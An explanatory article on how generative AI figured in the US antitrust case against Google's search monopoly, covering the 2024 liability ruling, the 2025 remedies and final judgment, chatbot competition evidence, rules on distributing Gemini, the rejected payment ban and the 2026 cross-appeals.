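# Generative AI in the US Google search monopoly case and its remedies

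## What was the Google search case about, and when did generative AI enter it?

*United States v. Google* is an antitrust case, filed in 2020, in which the US Department of Justice and dozens of states accused Google of illegally protecting its monopoly in web search. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., ruled for them on their main claims, and in September 2025 he decided what Google would have to do as a remedy. Generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, images or code, had little to do with the first decision but comes up throughout the second.

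### The monopoly and the contracts

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, forbids a company to monopolize a market. The plaintiffs (the Department of Justice and the states) had to prove that Google held monopoly power and that it had kept that power through exclusionary conduct, meaning conduct that shuts rivals out of competition. A company does not break this law just by being big or by winning nearly every customer with a better product.

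Monopoly power exists only in relation to a market, so Mehta first had to define the markets. One was general search services, meaning search engines such as Google or Bing that answer queries on any subject from an index of the web. Another was general search text advertising, the written ads that appear among the results. He found that Google had monopoly power in both. He also recognized a broader market for search advertising of all kinds, but found no monopoly there. According to the 2024 ruling, Google handled 89.2% of US queries in 2020, and nearly 95% of those on mobile devices. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that Mehta relied not only on market share but also on the high barriers facing any company that tries to enter.

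The exclusionary conduct was in Google's distribution agreements, the contracts under which other companies put its products in front of users, usually for a share of revenue. Above all, Google wanted to be the default search engine, the one a phone or browser uses unless its owner changes the setting. It paid distributors more than $26 billion in 2021.

The terms depended on the partner. Browser developers, chiefly Apple and Mozilla, made Google the out-of-the-box default in their browsers. Makers of Android phones, such as Samsung, signed a licence that gave them Google's popular apps, including the Play Store, only if they preloaded Google's search products. Phone makers and wireless carriers also signed revenue-share agreements, which paid them on terms that largely excluded rivals. In his remedies opinion of 2 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum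 Opinion* (2025), Mehta recalled finding that the phone makers' licences were exclusive in practice and that the revenue-share agreements formalised this exclusivity.

Exclusive contracts are not automatically illegal, even for a monopolist, so the judge had to determine how Google's contracts affected competition. He found that they closed off a substantial part of the search market and gave other companies less reason to invest in search. The finding that later mattered most for AI was that the contracts also denied rivals scale, the volume of user queries and resulting data that a search engine uses to improve.

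Scale in search reinforces itself. Each query produces data on which link the user clicked and how long the cursor hovered over it. A search engine with a lot of this data can rank its results better, which attracts more users and so more queries. A rival shut out of default placements gets fewer queries and improves more slowly. Its weaker results then give the next phone maker a sound commercial reason to choose Google again.

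Advertising revenue created a similar feedback loop. With no serious competitor, Google could raise the price of text ads and let their quality slip, while its rivals earned less and had less to reinvest. Mehta said the agreements "froze" the search ecosystem. Google argued that its contracts benefited consumers and related markets, but he rejected that defence.

The plaintiffs lost some of their claims. Before trial, Mehta threw out the states' claim that Google had harmed competition in how it treated specialized sites such as Expedia and TripAdvisor. After trial, he rejected another of the states' claims, about an advertising tool that supported Google's ads better than Microsoft's, because Google had no duty to help a rival. He also ruled for Google in 2023 on the part of the case about its voice-activated assistant, though the assistant later became an issue again.

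### One question, answered three ways

To see why a case about search contracts could become a case about chatbots, it helps to follow one query through each kind of system. Suppose someone asks in late 2025: "When did Taylor Swift and Travis Kelce get engaged?" (Mehta used the couple's 2025 engagement to make the same point.)

A general search engine does much of its work before a user enters a query. Its software visits web pages and stores information about them in an index. When a query arrives, the engine looks up pages that seem relevant, ranks them, and displays a list of links. The linked pages are likely to contain the answer, but the user has to read them to find it. The list can include this morning's news if the software has visited a news site this morning.

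A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in a sequence of tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and calculates how probable each possible next token is. Developers first train the model on enormous amounts of text, mostly from public web pages. This pre-training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its predictions, until those predictions reflect the text. A second stage, post-training, uses narrower data to make the model good at particular jobs, such as answering questions or writing code. When asked the question about the engagement, the model uses its trained parameters to produce a likely answer, token by token, without consulting a list of pages.

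That explains the knowledge cutoff. A model whose training data ends in October 2024 contains nothing about an engagement in 2025. Retraining it on newer data takes weeks or months and costs a lot of money, so retraining cannot keep up with the day's news.

Prediction also explains many of the errors. Training does not store text the way a database does. Models tend to be reasonably accurate on facts that appear often in their training data and worse on obscure ones, and they can fail to retain information from that data. A model still makes a prediction when it lacks a fact, so if asked for a date, it may supply one that only looks right. This is usually called hallucination. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, described such statements in his testimony as "maybe probable to be true but not actually true".

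Grounding joins the two systems. It means giving a language model retrieved material, often search results, so that its answer rests on current facts. For the engagement question it goes like this:

1. The model turns the user's question into a search query.
2. The chatbot's software sends that query to a search engine.
3. The engine returns its top results, and the software feeds text from them to the model along with the original question.
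4. The model writes an answer based on that text, often with links to the pages.

Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, told the court in simple terms that the model reads the ten links a person would otherwise have had to open. Engineers often call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Grounding reduces hallucinations and gets around the training cutoff, but it makes the chatbot depend on the quality of its search results. A Microsoft witness testified that the company's generative AI products treat search results as fact, so poor results lead to poor answers. OpenAI began building its own search index because it had trouble with the quality of outside search providers.

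Google grounds its Gemini models with an internal system called FastSearch, which fetches fewer documents than ordinary Google Search. This makes it faster, but its results are somewhat lower in quality. Other companies can buy grounding on Google's search results through its cloud service Vertex AI. They receive information drawn from the results, but not the ranked results themselves. Google says this limit protects its intellectual property.

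The advantage at issue in the search case therefore carries over to chatbots, at least in part. If scale improves search results, and better search results improve chatbot answers, then a company that gained scale unlawfully has a head start in both businesses. The size of its head start in chatbots is harder to estimate, because a good chatbot also needs a good model, and Google's rivals had good models.

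In 2024 Google also added generative AI to its search engine by introducing AI Overviews, which uses a language model to summarize search results at the top of the page.

### What changed between the two trials

The first trial, on whether Google had broken the law, ran from September to November 2023. ChatGPT was nearly a year old by then, and Google had released its own chatbot, Bard, that February, but no witness testified that generative AI posed a near-term threat to general search engines. In his August 2024 ruling, Mehta discussed AI largely as a way for search engines to improve, and found that it had not replaced the components of search.

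The second trial, on remedies, opened in April 2025, and its first witness focused on generative AI as an emerging competitor to search. Mehta wrote in the remedies opinion that the technology had "changed the course of this case". By then tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they would once have looked up with a search engine, but he thought chatbots were still not close to replacing search engines.

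The plaintiffs feared that Google would capture the generative AI market with the same methods that had worked in search, and they designed many of their proposed remedies to prevent this. Google answered that generative AI was already fiercely competitive and that further restrictions would unfairly hold it back. It also objected that generative AI products were outside the markets in which Mehta had found a violation.

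That objection has some force. The court had ruled against contracts for distributing a search engine, and the plaintiffs now wanted an order that also covered products for which the court had made no finding of monopoly. But Google had weakened its own position by proposing an injunction that barred exclusive deals for its Gemini app and for Google Assistant. The voice assistant had dropped out of the case in 2023, and Google had since been upgrading it with a language model.

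Mehta brought generative AI into the remedies mainly because a chatbot grounded in search retrieves information for people much as a search engine does. He also cited the remedies in the Microsoft antitrust litigation of the early 2000s as precedent for reaching beyond the original market. His opinion gave the proceedings two roughly equal purposes, to revive competition in search and to keep Google's dominance there from spreading to AI.

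### What a court may try to achieve

Precedent limits what a judge can order after finding a violation of Section 2. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December, which accompanied the final judgment, Mehta restated the aims that precedent sets for a remedy. It should free the market from the anticompetitive conduct, deny the defendant the fruits of the violation, and leave in place no practices likely to produce a monopoly in future.

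All of these aims applied here. A ban on exclusive contracts serves the first. Scale was one of the fruits of Google's violation, which is the argument for making it share some of its search data. The third aim concerns the future, and it gives the strongest grounds for covering generative AI, where the worry was about deals Google had not yet made.

Once the government has proved a violation, courts should resolve doubts about the remedy in its favour. But every remedy needs supporting evidence, and an exclusionary act does not by itself justify every measure that might increase competition. Breaking up a company also requires a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Mehta rejected the plaintiffs' request that Google be made to sell its Chrome browser, partly because they had not shown this connection. According to the Congressional Research Service,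 he saw ample evidence that lawful factors, such as better search quality and steady innovation, had played an important part in keeping Google dominant.

Generative AI made the judgment harder because the court had to make a forecast. Courts normally settle disputes about what has already happened, but Mehta wrote that the parties in this case wanted him to look into a crystal ball, which was "[n]ot exactly a judge's forte".

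### From the complaint to the cross-appeals

- 20 October 2020: The Department of Justice and 11 states file their complaint. Another 38 states and territories sue about two months later, and the court combines the cases.
- 12 September to 16 November 2023: The court holds the liability trial.
- 5 August 2024: Mehta rules that Google violated Section 2.
- 20 November 2024: The plaintiffs file their first proposed judgment. Google files its own a month later.
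- April and May 2025: The court hears evidence on remedies from nearly 50 witnesses, then closing arguments on 30 May.
- 2 September 2025: Mehta issues the remedies opinion and tells the parties to draft a judgment together. They cannot agree and submit rival versions.
- 5 December 2025: Mehta enters the final judgment, the binding order that puts the remedies opinion into effect.
- 16 January 2026: Google files its notice of appeal. The plaintiffs appeal as well.

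The federal appeals court in Washington has consolidated the appeals, as the caption on Google's statement of issues shows. Google filed a 100-page opening brief on 22 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. The enforcers want the court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* reported on 30 July 2026.

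The states base their case for a payment ban on the second aim of a remedy. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that, without a ban, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google replies by returning to the difference between outcompeting rivals and excluding them. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (5 October 2026) quotes the company as arguing, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws."

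In Mehta's court, the parties are also disputing how to carry out the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* describes Google's complaint that the enforcers are demanding measures beyond what Mehta intended.

The Department of Justice and Google jointly asked the appeals court to give the case priority and hear oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. As of 5 December, the argument appears not to have taken place. The latest recordings from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which run to 20 November, do not include the Google case, and no news report has surfaced that the court has set a date.

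## Do chatbots compete with search engines?

Both sides in the remedies hearing relied on the view that chatbots partly compete with search engines. Google wanted the court to count chatbots as competition when deciding how much relief was necessary, but not when deciding which companies the relief should help. The plaintiffs wanted the court to see chatbots as a possible future threat to Google that Google could still suppress.

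*How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes a 2024 blog post in which Google argued, before the hearing began, that AI was making the industry "even more competitive". The antitrust treatise by Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp offers legal support for this argument. It accepts that a court need not use aggressive means to force open a monopolized market if new technology is making the old system obsolete. But Google also objected that generative AI products lay outside the markets in the case.

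The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) argued in a 29 May filing that search had given Google an advantage in generative AI. Yet the plaintiffs' lawyer had conceded in the opening statement that generative AI "is not a replacement" for search today.

The plaintiffs' two positions fit together fairly well, because a monopolist gains most from shutting out a rival before it becomes a full substitute. Google's positions are harder to reconcile. If chatbots are outside the search market, fierce competition among them does not prove that anyone restrains Google in search. Google could reply that a product outside a market can still put pressure on it, but that is very close to the plaintiffs' reason for including AI in the remedy.

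### What the witnesses said

Witnesses from both OpenAI and Google described search engines and chatbots as a Venn diagram, according to the remedies opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. They were Nick Turley of OpenAI, Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, and Nick Fox, another senior Google executive. Both kinds of product answer questions that ask for information, but only chatbots write code, make images or keep people company. Since the two companies compete directly, their agreement is good evidence that the overlap exists, though Judge Mehta did not estimate its size.

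Navigational queries, in which someone types the name of a website to get to it, are on the search side of the diagram. They made up nearly 12% of Google's queries, including the five most common. A Perplexity executive testified that they were not a core use of its product. People also rarely used chatbots for commercial queries, such as a search for a hotel or a blender.

Google said in its appeal brief, according to PPC Land, that only about 20% of its queries are commercial and that the rest earn it nothing. Chatbots could therefore take a lot of Google's traffic with little effect on its advertising revenue if they mainly drew non-commercial queries, although Google would still lose the data those queries produce.

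Nobody at the hearing expected this gap to last. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saw "nothing which is fundamentally different" between commercial and other queries, and noted that ChatGPT had just launched a shopping feature. Perplexity already placed ads below its answers. Sissie Hsiao, who had led Google's Gemini app, said a chatbot would probably need a search index or retailers' databases to report what was for sale and at what price. Gemini carried no ads at the time, and Google wanted to send Gemini users to Search for commercial queries, where it could show them ads.

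Eddy Cue of Apple, whom Google had called as a witness, gave the testimony that drew the most attention. He said Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April 2025 for the first time in 22 years, and he attributed the fall to AI. Google's shares dropped by as much as 8% the day he testified, Fortune (2025) reported. Google responded that it continued to see "overall query growth", including more queries from Apple's devices and platforms. Search Engine Land noted that Google had avoided mentioning Safari, and Heise's *Fewer searches with Google in Safari* points out that Google gave no details.

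Both accounts can be true, because an iPhone owner who switches from Safari to Google's app makes fewer searches in Safari but not fewer on Google. Cue's figure also covered only one month, and Apple had a stake in the case. The plaintiffs wanted to end payments that had brought it an estimated $20 billion in 2022, and evidence that AI was already eroding search made ending them look less necessary. Mehta seems to have been unsure why searches fell. In his findings of fact, he wrote that the decline was "perhaps" due to chatbots, and 57 pages later that it was "likely" due to them.

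Google's internal figures gave little sign that chatbots were taking queries from Search. Reid testified that Google's US search queries had risen by 1.5% to 2% since the launch of AI Overviews. Mehta wrote that the feature had "potentially strengthened" Google's position. "Potentially" is a reasonable qualification, because the figure only compares queries before and after the launch, and other things may have contributed to the rise. Hsiao testified that Google tracks how much chatbots "cannibalize" Search, and that Gemini was not diverting queries significantly. But Gemini was much smaller than ChatGPT, so its effect on Search is a poor guide to ChatGPT's effect.

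Google also claimed that AI had made search engines themselves more competitive. Mehta concluded that AI had improved search but had "not yet fundamentally altered market dynamics". Bing and Neeva were the test cases. Microsoft built language models into Bing and came to believe it had closed the quality gap with Google, at least on desktop computers. Yet no new distributor made Bing its default, and Mehta knew of no market share it had gained. Neeva, a start-up that built its search engine on AI technology, could not compete without better distribution and left the market.

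That is a strong answer to the claim about search engines, but a weaker one to the claim about chatbots. ChatGPT already had more than 100 million daily users at the end of 2024, when Apple was only beginning to build it into its devices.

### An 85% share of a competitive market

The court's figures on chatbot use were Google's estimate of daily queries as of 28 March 2025 and OpenAI's calculation of US market shares in December 2024.

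| Chatbot | Daily queries (Google's estimate) | US share (OpenAI's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | about 85% |
| Meta AI | over 200 million | – |
| Gemini | about 140 million | 7% |
| Grok | 75 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 50 million | – |
| Perplexity | 30 million | about 5%, together with Microsoft's Copilot |
| Claude | – | 3% |

ChatGPT had about 71% of the queries listed, according to Google's numbers. OpenAI's higher figure may partly reflect its choice of competitors, since its shares add up to 100% without Meta AI, Grok or DeepSeek. Requests to debug code also count as queries, so not every ChatGPT query was one that Google had lost.

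Mehta found the field "highly competitive", even though one company had most of the usage on either estimate. He relied mainly on facts about who could build a good model. Grok and DeepSeek had reached the top ten within months. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, which showed that capital was plentiful. Developers kept overtaking one another in quality, and Google's models had no distinct advantage on technical benchmarks. Rival chatbots had also won some distribution deals, such as Perplexity's with Motorola.

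These facts are compatible with an 85% share. Monopoly power depends on barriers to entry as well as size, and a large share of a market barely two years old may not last. Google's share of search was more worrying because it had grown from 80% to 89.2% over 11 years in which hardly anyone entered. Still, a close race to build the best model does not prove that ordinary users are willing to switch chatbots. Many of the witnesses who described the competition as fierce worked for Google or OpenAI, which both had reason to say so. Mehta did not have to decide whether OpenAI had market power, and his finding does not show that it lacked such power.

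Google now cites the 85% figure in its appeal. According to PPC Land, Google argues that a court cannot be correcting a wrong by Google in a market that another company dominates. But the remedy was meant to produce a challenger to Google in search as well as to protect weak chatbots from Gemini, and a very popular chatbot is the obvious candidate. Google's objection would be good if protecting weak chatbots were the only aim.

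### How AI entered the remedy

Mehta did not have to find that chatbots belonged to the search market. He took his test from *New York v. Microsoft*, a 2002 decision on the remedies for Microsoft's illegal protection of its Windows monopoly. That case was about middleware, meaning programs such as the Netscape browser that ran on several operating systems and might have made users less dependent on Windows. By the remedies stage there were newer technologies, such as server software, that posed a similar threat but were not middleware in the original sense. To decide whether the remedy could cover them, the court asked two questions:

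1. Can the new product function in a similar way to the products at the centre of the original case?
2. Does it already have a reasonable possibility of loosening the monopoly's hold on the market?

Mehta answered yes to both questions for chatbots. On function, he went back to his 2024 ruling, which had defined the search market partly by the ability "to fulfill a broad array of informational needs", and chatbots had that ability too. Google had described chatbots in similar terms in its draft judgment. It was also adding AI Overviews and a more conversational "AI Mode" to its search engine, which made it harder to argue that chatbots and search engines were separate products.

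On the second question he relied heavily on Cue. When asked who could genuinely compete with Google to be Safari's default, Cue dismissed the existing search engines and named "the Perplexities, the OpenAIs of the world". He said Apple was "actively looking at" adding an AI search option to Safari. This was a qualified prediction, since Fortune reported that Perplexity would probably not become the default, but the test requires only a reasonable possibility.

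Because of that low threshold, Mehta could hold that AI had not changed the search market and still include AI companies in the remedy. To justify minimal relief, Google needed to show that AI was already restoring competition, which is much harder than showing that it might.

Google also relied on what Mehta had said in 2024 about Branch, a start-up whose software searched inside the apps on a phone. He had refused to find that Google's contracts held back such "search-adjacent" technology. He answered Google that the claim about Branch had failed for lack of evidence. Branch's chief executive had said that its product did not overlap with web search, and nothing showed that it could become a substitute for Google. Mehta thought the evidence on chatbots "overwhelmingly points the other way". The distinction seems sound as far as function goes, since nobody from OpenAI denied that chatbots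 overlap with web search.

On appeal, Google reads the Microsoft decision more narrowly. According to PPC Land, it argues that the court in that case helped only products that resembled middleware and refused to help others. Google also says the plaintiffs never argued that it had blocked generative AI products that could have helped other search engines compete. This is its best point, because Mehta found that Google's contracts had harmed rival search engines but made no equivalent finding about chatbots.

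Its claim that generative AI products "did not even exist" at the time of the conduct is weaker. Google renewed its contract with Apple in 2021 for a term running through 2026, so the contract was in force when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

### What counts as a generative AI product

After deciding to include AI in its order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had to define the term. The plaintiffs proposed covering any application, service, feature or tool that "involves or makes use of" generative AI. Google proposed narrower terms that might have excluded everything except Gemini, Google Assistant and mobile apps. In its opinion of 5 December 2025, the court combined the two proposals. The final definition keeps the plaintiffs' broad list of forms but adds a condition from Google's draft. The product must have "among its principal functions" answering information-seeking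 prompts on a wide variety of topics, using a broad range of publicly available information.

ChatGPT easily qualifies. Turley called answering questions one of the core uses that brought people to it. ChatGPT also writes poems and code, but answering questions only has to be one of its principal functions. It qualifies whether someone uses it on a phone or a computer.

A program that only turns descriptions into pictures does not qualify because it does not answer questions, though it is generative AI and the plaintiffs' draft would have covered it. ChatGPT is covered even when it makes pictures, because of the other things it does.

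An AI feature in Gmail that drafts a reply to a message also falls outside the definition, because it doesn't answer questions on a wide variety of topics or draw on a broad range of public information. The plaintiffs told the court they had not intended to include such features in Gmail, Photos or Drive. Mehta replied that their wording "unequivocally" included them. A button in Gmail that opens an assistant able to answer questions about anything is a harder case. It probably counts, because the definition covers features as well as whole products, but the court did not rule on such an example.

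Whether a Google AI tool meets the definition affects which rules apply to it. For example, under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), Google may not make a phone maker install a Google product that meets the definition in order to get the Play Store. That rule doesn't cover a Google AI tool outside the definition, unless the tool falls under another of the judgment's terms.

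### The evidence since the hearing

Commentators still disagree about how much chatbots compete with search engines. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that innovation did what the court could not, but accepts that chatbots are not pure substitutes for search engines.

Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali, two technology policy specialists, told the appeals court the opposite in August 2026. PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy* (2026) describes their main analogy, borrowed from the Federal Trade Commission. A supermarket that starts selling pet food competes with pet shops, but pet shops do not threaten its dominance in groceries, because nobody can do the weekly shop at a pet shop. The analogy works for navigational queries but is less convincing for ordinary questions, which people can and do ask a chatbot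 instead of Google.

Thayer and Ramzanali also write in ProMarket that Mehta's reasoning depended on the idea that AI "could discipline that monopoly", which is a little unfair to him. He wrote that AI might prove a game changer, but also found that no rival had taken market share from Google and that AI alone would not restore competition.

The newer figures mostly describe Google's own use of AI. Similarweb, a web analytics company, found AI Overviews on 43.1% of Google searches in May 2026, while Adthena, a search advertising firm, found them on 18% of US searches in June. According to PPC Land, nobody has published an explanation for the gap. Similarweb also estimated that AI Mode had 279 million visits in May, and ranked google.com the world's most visited website on 1 July. None of these figures includes the questions people now take to ChatGPT instead of Google.

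The 85% figure is probably out of date. PPC Land has reported that ChatGPT is losing web share to Gemini and Claude, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini would power Siri. *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*, from the campaign group American Economic Liberties Project, argues that Google is using the profits and data from its search monopoly to dominate generative AI, as the plaintiffs feared. Google could equally present ChatGPT's shrinking lead as proof of competition, but it would then have to stop citing the 85% figure.

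The best new evidence on advertising comes from a randomized experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users, published in April 2026. When an AI Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary links to other websites fell by 39.8%, while clicks on ads stayed flat. Google can apparently answer more questions with AI on its results page without losing ad clicks.

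## What limits on Google's own AI business did the government seek, and which did the court impose?

The plaintiffs wanted to restrict Google's investments in other AI companies and how it promotes its own AI products. Mehta mostly granted the restrictions on conduct similar to what he had found illegal, which cover Google's contracts with phone makers, carriers and browser developers. He refused nearly everything else, including a payment ban that he thought might well help competition.

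### From selling AI stakes to giving notice

In November 2024 the plaintiffs proposed barring Google from owning or acquiring any interest in a search rival, a search distributor or a rival AI product that answers queries. The ban would have covered existing investments, so Google would have had to sell its stake in Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The New York Times, citing legal filings, reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat.

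Anthropic objected in February 2025, telling the court that the proposal would hurt it and help its larger rivals. Anthropic was protecting its own funding, but the plan also conflicted with the plaintiffs' aim of protecting small chatbots from Google. Claude was one of those chatbots, and a forced sale would have deprived Anthropic of a wealthy investor.

The plaintiffs dropped the proposed ban a month later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) attributes the change to evidence gathered before the hearing, which indicated that a ban could have "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The plaintiffs still worried that Google would use its capital to gain influence over AI companies, so they asked that Google be required to give notice of its investments in them instead.

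The notice requirement would have applied when Google bought any interest in a competitor in search or search text ads, or started or expanded a partnership with one. It would also have covered such deals with any company that controlled a generative AI product or a search access point, meaning a place where people start a search, such as a browser's address bar. Google would have had to tell the plaintiffs 30 days before closing a deal, and could not have closed it until 30 days after giving them all the information they requested.

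The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 already requires companies to report many large deals to the federal antitrust agencies and then wait before closing them. In 2025, the reporting threshold was $126.4 million.

If Google had agreed in 2025 to buy 5% of a small chatbot developer for $40 million, the 1976 act would have let it close the deal the same day without telling the government. The investment notice would have given the plaintiffs at least a month to examine the purchase, but they would still have had to persuade a court to stop it.

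If Google had agreed to buy $600 million of voting shares in a larger developer, it would ordinarily have had to report the purchase under the 1976 act. The plaintiffs' clause would then have added no requirement, because it exempted any deal that already had to be reported under that act.

Mehta described the clause as, in effect, a duty to report deals below the threshold. Its wording went somewhat further, because it also covered deals that the 1976 act generally does not, whatever their size. These include purchases of non-voting shares and partnerships, such as one to build a chatbot, in which neither company buys part of the other. A further investment in Anthropic on the terms reported in 2025 might therefore have required notice under the clause but not under the act.

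Judge Mehta refused to impose the notice requirement because his 2024 ruling had found no anticompetitive acquisition or joint venture. In *New York v. Microsoft*, the decision he had relied on to bring chatbots into the remedy, the court had rejected a similar requirement as "so far removed from any liability in this case". That requirement was much broader and would have made Microsoft give 60 days' notice of investments in fields as distant as cable television and insurance. Mehta acknowledged the difference but thought the same objection applied, since a court may not use an injunction to prevent future antitrust violations unrelated to the proven ones.

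That reasoning is persuasive against a forced sale but less so against a notice requirement, which would have delayed deals by about a month without prohibiting any. Still, the plaintiffs asked the court to monitor a kind of conduct that had played no part in the case, and the federal government has not challenged the refusal in its cross-appeal.

### The rules for distributing Gemini

Contracts were different, because Google had broken the law through contracts. Mehta used Google's own draft, which already covered the Gemini app and Google Assistant, as his starting point. Under the remedies opinion, Google may not:

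- make a phone maker distribute Search, Chrome, Assistant or Gemini in order to license the Play Store or any other Google app;
- make payments for placing one of these products depend on placing another;
- make payments depend on keeping one of them on a device, browser or search access point for more than a year;
- stop a partner from distributing a rival search engine, browser or generative AI product at the same time.

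Google's draft judgment guaranteed that browser developers could promote other search engines, and Mehta extended the guarantee to chatbots. He also specified that Google could not make an exclusive deal with Apple for any of Google's generative AI products, either in Safari or on Apple's devices. He found Google's definition of its Gemini app too narrow because Google might launch another AI product while the judgment was in force.

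Google had already changed its behaviour under the threat of an order. AT&T had worried that adding Perplexity as an alternative assistant might breach its revenue-share agreement with Google. On 17 April 2025, days before the remedies hearing, Google sent letters to AT&T, Verizon and Motorola waiving restrictions on other companies' assistants or confirming that none applied. Mehta welcomed the letters but still wanted a binding order.

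One Gemini contract, Google's agreement with Samsung, took effect worldwide on 1 January 2025 and was to run to the end of 2027, with an automatic one-year renewal. Under it, Samsung earns money only on phones and tablets that meet Google's conditions. A new device must come with the Gemini app installed, and Gemini must open by default when someone holds down the side button or says the wake phrase. Devices with suitable hardware must also carry Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the device.

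In return, Google makes fixed monthly payments that depend on usage targets, pays a bounty for each qualifying device activated, and gives Samsung a share of Gemini's advertising and subscription revenue. The public version of the opinion leaves out the amounts.

This agreement met much of what Mehta later ordered. Samsung could install ChatGPT or Perplexity alongside Gemini and give them other buttons, wake phrases or a place on the home screen. The companies had a separate contract for search, which did not require Samsung to promote Gemini. Samsung could also leave the Gemini agreement each year.

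The main difficulty with the Samsung agreement was its length. Mehta had found that contracts lasting several years helped to shut out rivals, because a competitor had to persuade a distributor to break an existing deal. In the remedies opinion he referred to a one-year option, which could have meant an annual right to leave. The stricter final judgment requires contracts for default placement, including for generative AI products, to end within a year. A three-year term for Gemini on Samsung's side button does not meet that requirement, even with an exit clause.

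None of these limits prevents a distributor from preferring Google. Apple appears free to go ahead with a Gemini-powered Siri, provided Google does not get exclusivity in return. Samsung can choose Gemini every year, and Google can pay it to do so.

The plaintiffs also wanted a general ban on retaliation, partly because distributors might fear offending Google even without an exclusive contract. A Perplexity executive had compared Google to a "mob boss" in a social media post. Mehta found that the executive could not give an actual example of retaliation, whereas the court in the Microsoft case had found real threats and reprisals. Mehta also found a ban on retaliating "in any form" too vague to enforce, and he rejected a catch-all ban on evading the judgment for similar reasons.

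### Why Google may still pay for placement

The contract rules limit what Google can demand from distributors in return for payment. The payment ban would have stopped most of those payments by barring Google from paying distributors for search traffic or search placement, even under a contract that left them free to promote its rivals.

Mehta thought the reasons for banning revenue-share payments were "sound". The payments give distributors an incentive to keep sending people to Google, and they gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine. Eddy Cue of Apple testified that he could not say he disagreed with the point about Apple. The revenue was also one of the fruits of Google's violation. Tasneem Chipty, the plaintiffs' economist, predicted that a ban could shift 31% of queries to Google's competitors, but Mehta found the estimate too speculative. Chipty had assumed that distributors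 would switch to a search engine that could pay them, then acknowledged that they might not switch on the first day.

The judge worried that banning Google's payments for default placement would harm distributors. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, would have had two bad choices. It could keep Google as the default and earn nothing, while Google received the same traffic for free. Or it could switch to a rival such as Bing, but some users would then go back to Google by themselves, and the rival could offer less because it no longer had to outbid Google. A Mozilla witness said the lost income could start a downward spiral that put Firefox out of business.

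Samsung warned of higher phone prices or fewer features, and carriers said the payments helped them subsidize phones. Cue said losing the money "just lets [Apple] do less".

All these companies were defending their own income, which is a reason to discount their predictions somewhat. The testimony of Chipty, the plaintiffs' own expert, is harder to dismiss. She accepted that payments might fall in the early years and did not dispute that consumers might suffer in the short term. She expected consumers to gain in the long run but could not say how long that would take.

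A study by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues gave Mehta another reason for caution. It approximated a payment ban by modelling what would happen if Bing became the default in all desktop browsers. Google's share fell significantly, but so did consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. Many users who preferred Google would not notice the change or bother to reverse it.

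Mehta acknowledged that Google could pay more than its rivals and that distributors would therefore have a reason to stay with it. But generative AI made him more comfortable with the payments than he would have been in 2023. Investors had once treated internet search as a "no fly zone", but established companies and start-ups now had hundreds of billions of dollars to develop products that might threaten it. This gave him "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors for distribution if superior products emerge".

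The condition at the end of that sentence matters because capital helps a company build a better chatbot but does not give it Google's advertising income from each query. Google may still outbid a rival with a slightly better product for default placement. Mehta's hope is more plausible if a product is so good that phone makers would accept less money to offer it, or if an AI company is willing to lose money on distribution for years.

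The judge said he would revisit a payment ban, or a milder measure, if the other remedies did not substantially restore competition. One milder measure would let Google pay for distribution but not for default placement. The plaintiffs had not proposed this as an alternative, and he had too little evidence to predict how distributors would respond.

### The fight over payments on appeal

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, says in *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search* that allowing the payments to continue "will leave the monopoly largely intact". It argues that the payments work like exclusive contracts because no competitor can match them. They may often have that effect, but under the new rules a distributor can take Google's money and still promote a rival, which it often could not do before.

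The American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief* criticises Mehta's use of AI as a reason for restraint. It argues that his "hope" was really a doubt about whether competition would recover, and that the law required him to resolve such doubts in the plaintiffs' favour. Eight economists, legal experts and technologists have also asked for a stronger remedy, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v Google Amicus Brief*.

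The federal government argues more narrowly that a judge must first work out which remedies would restore competition, and may consider hardship to others only when choosing between remedies that would work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) draws this rule from a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont, which had illegally acquired stock in General Motors. The trial judge in that case refused to make du Pont sell the shares, because a sale would hurt innocent shareholders, and ordered it to give up its voting rights instead. The Supreme Court overturned his order.

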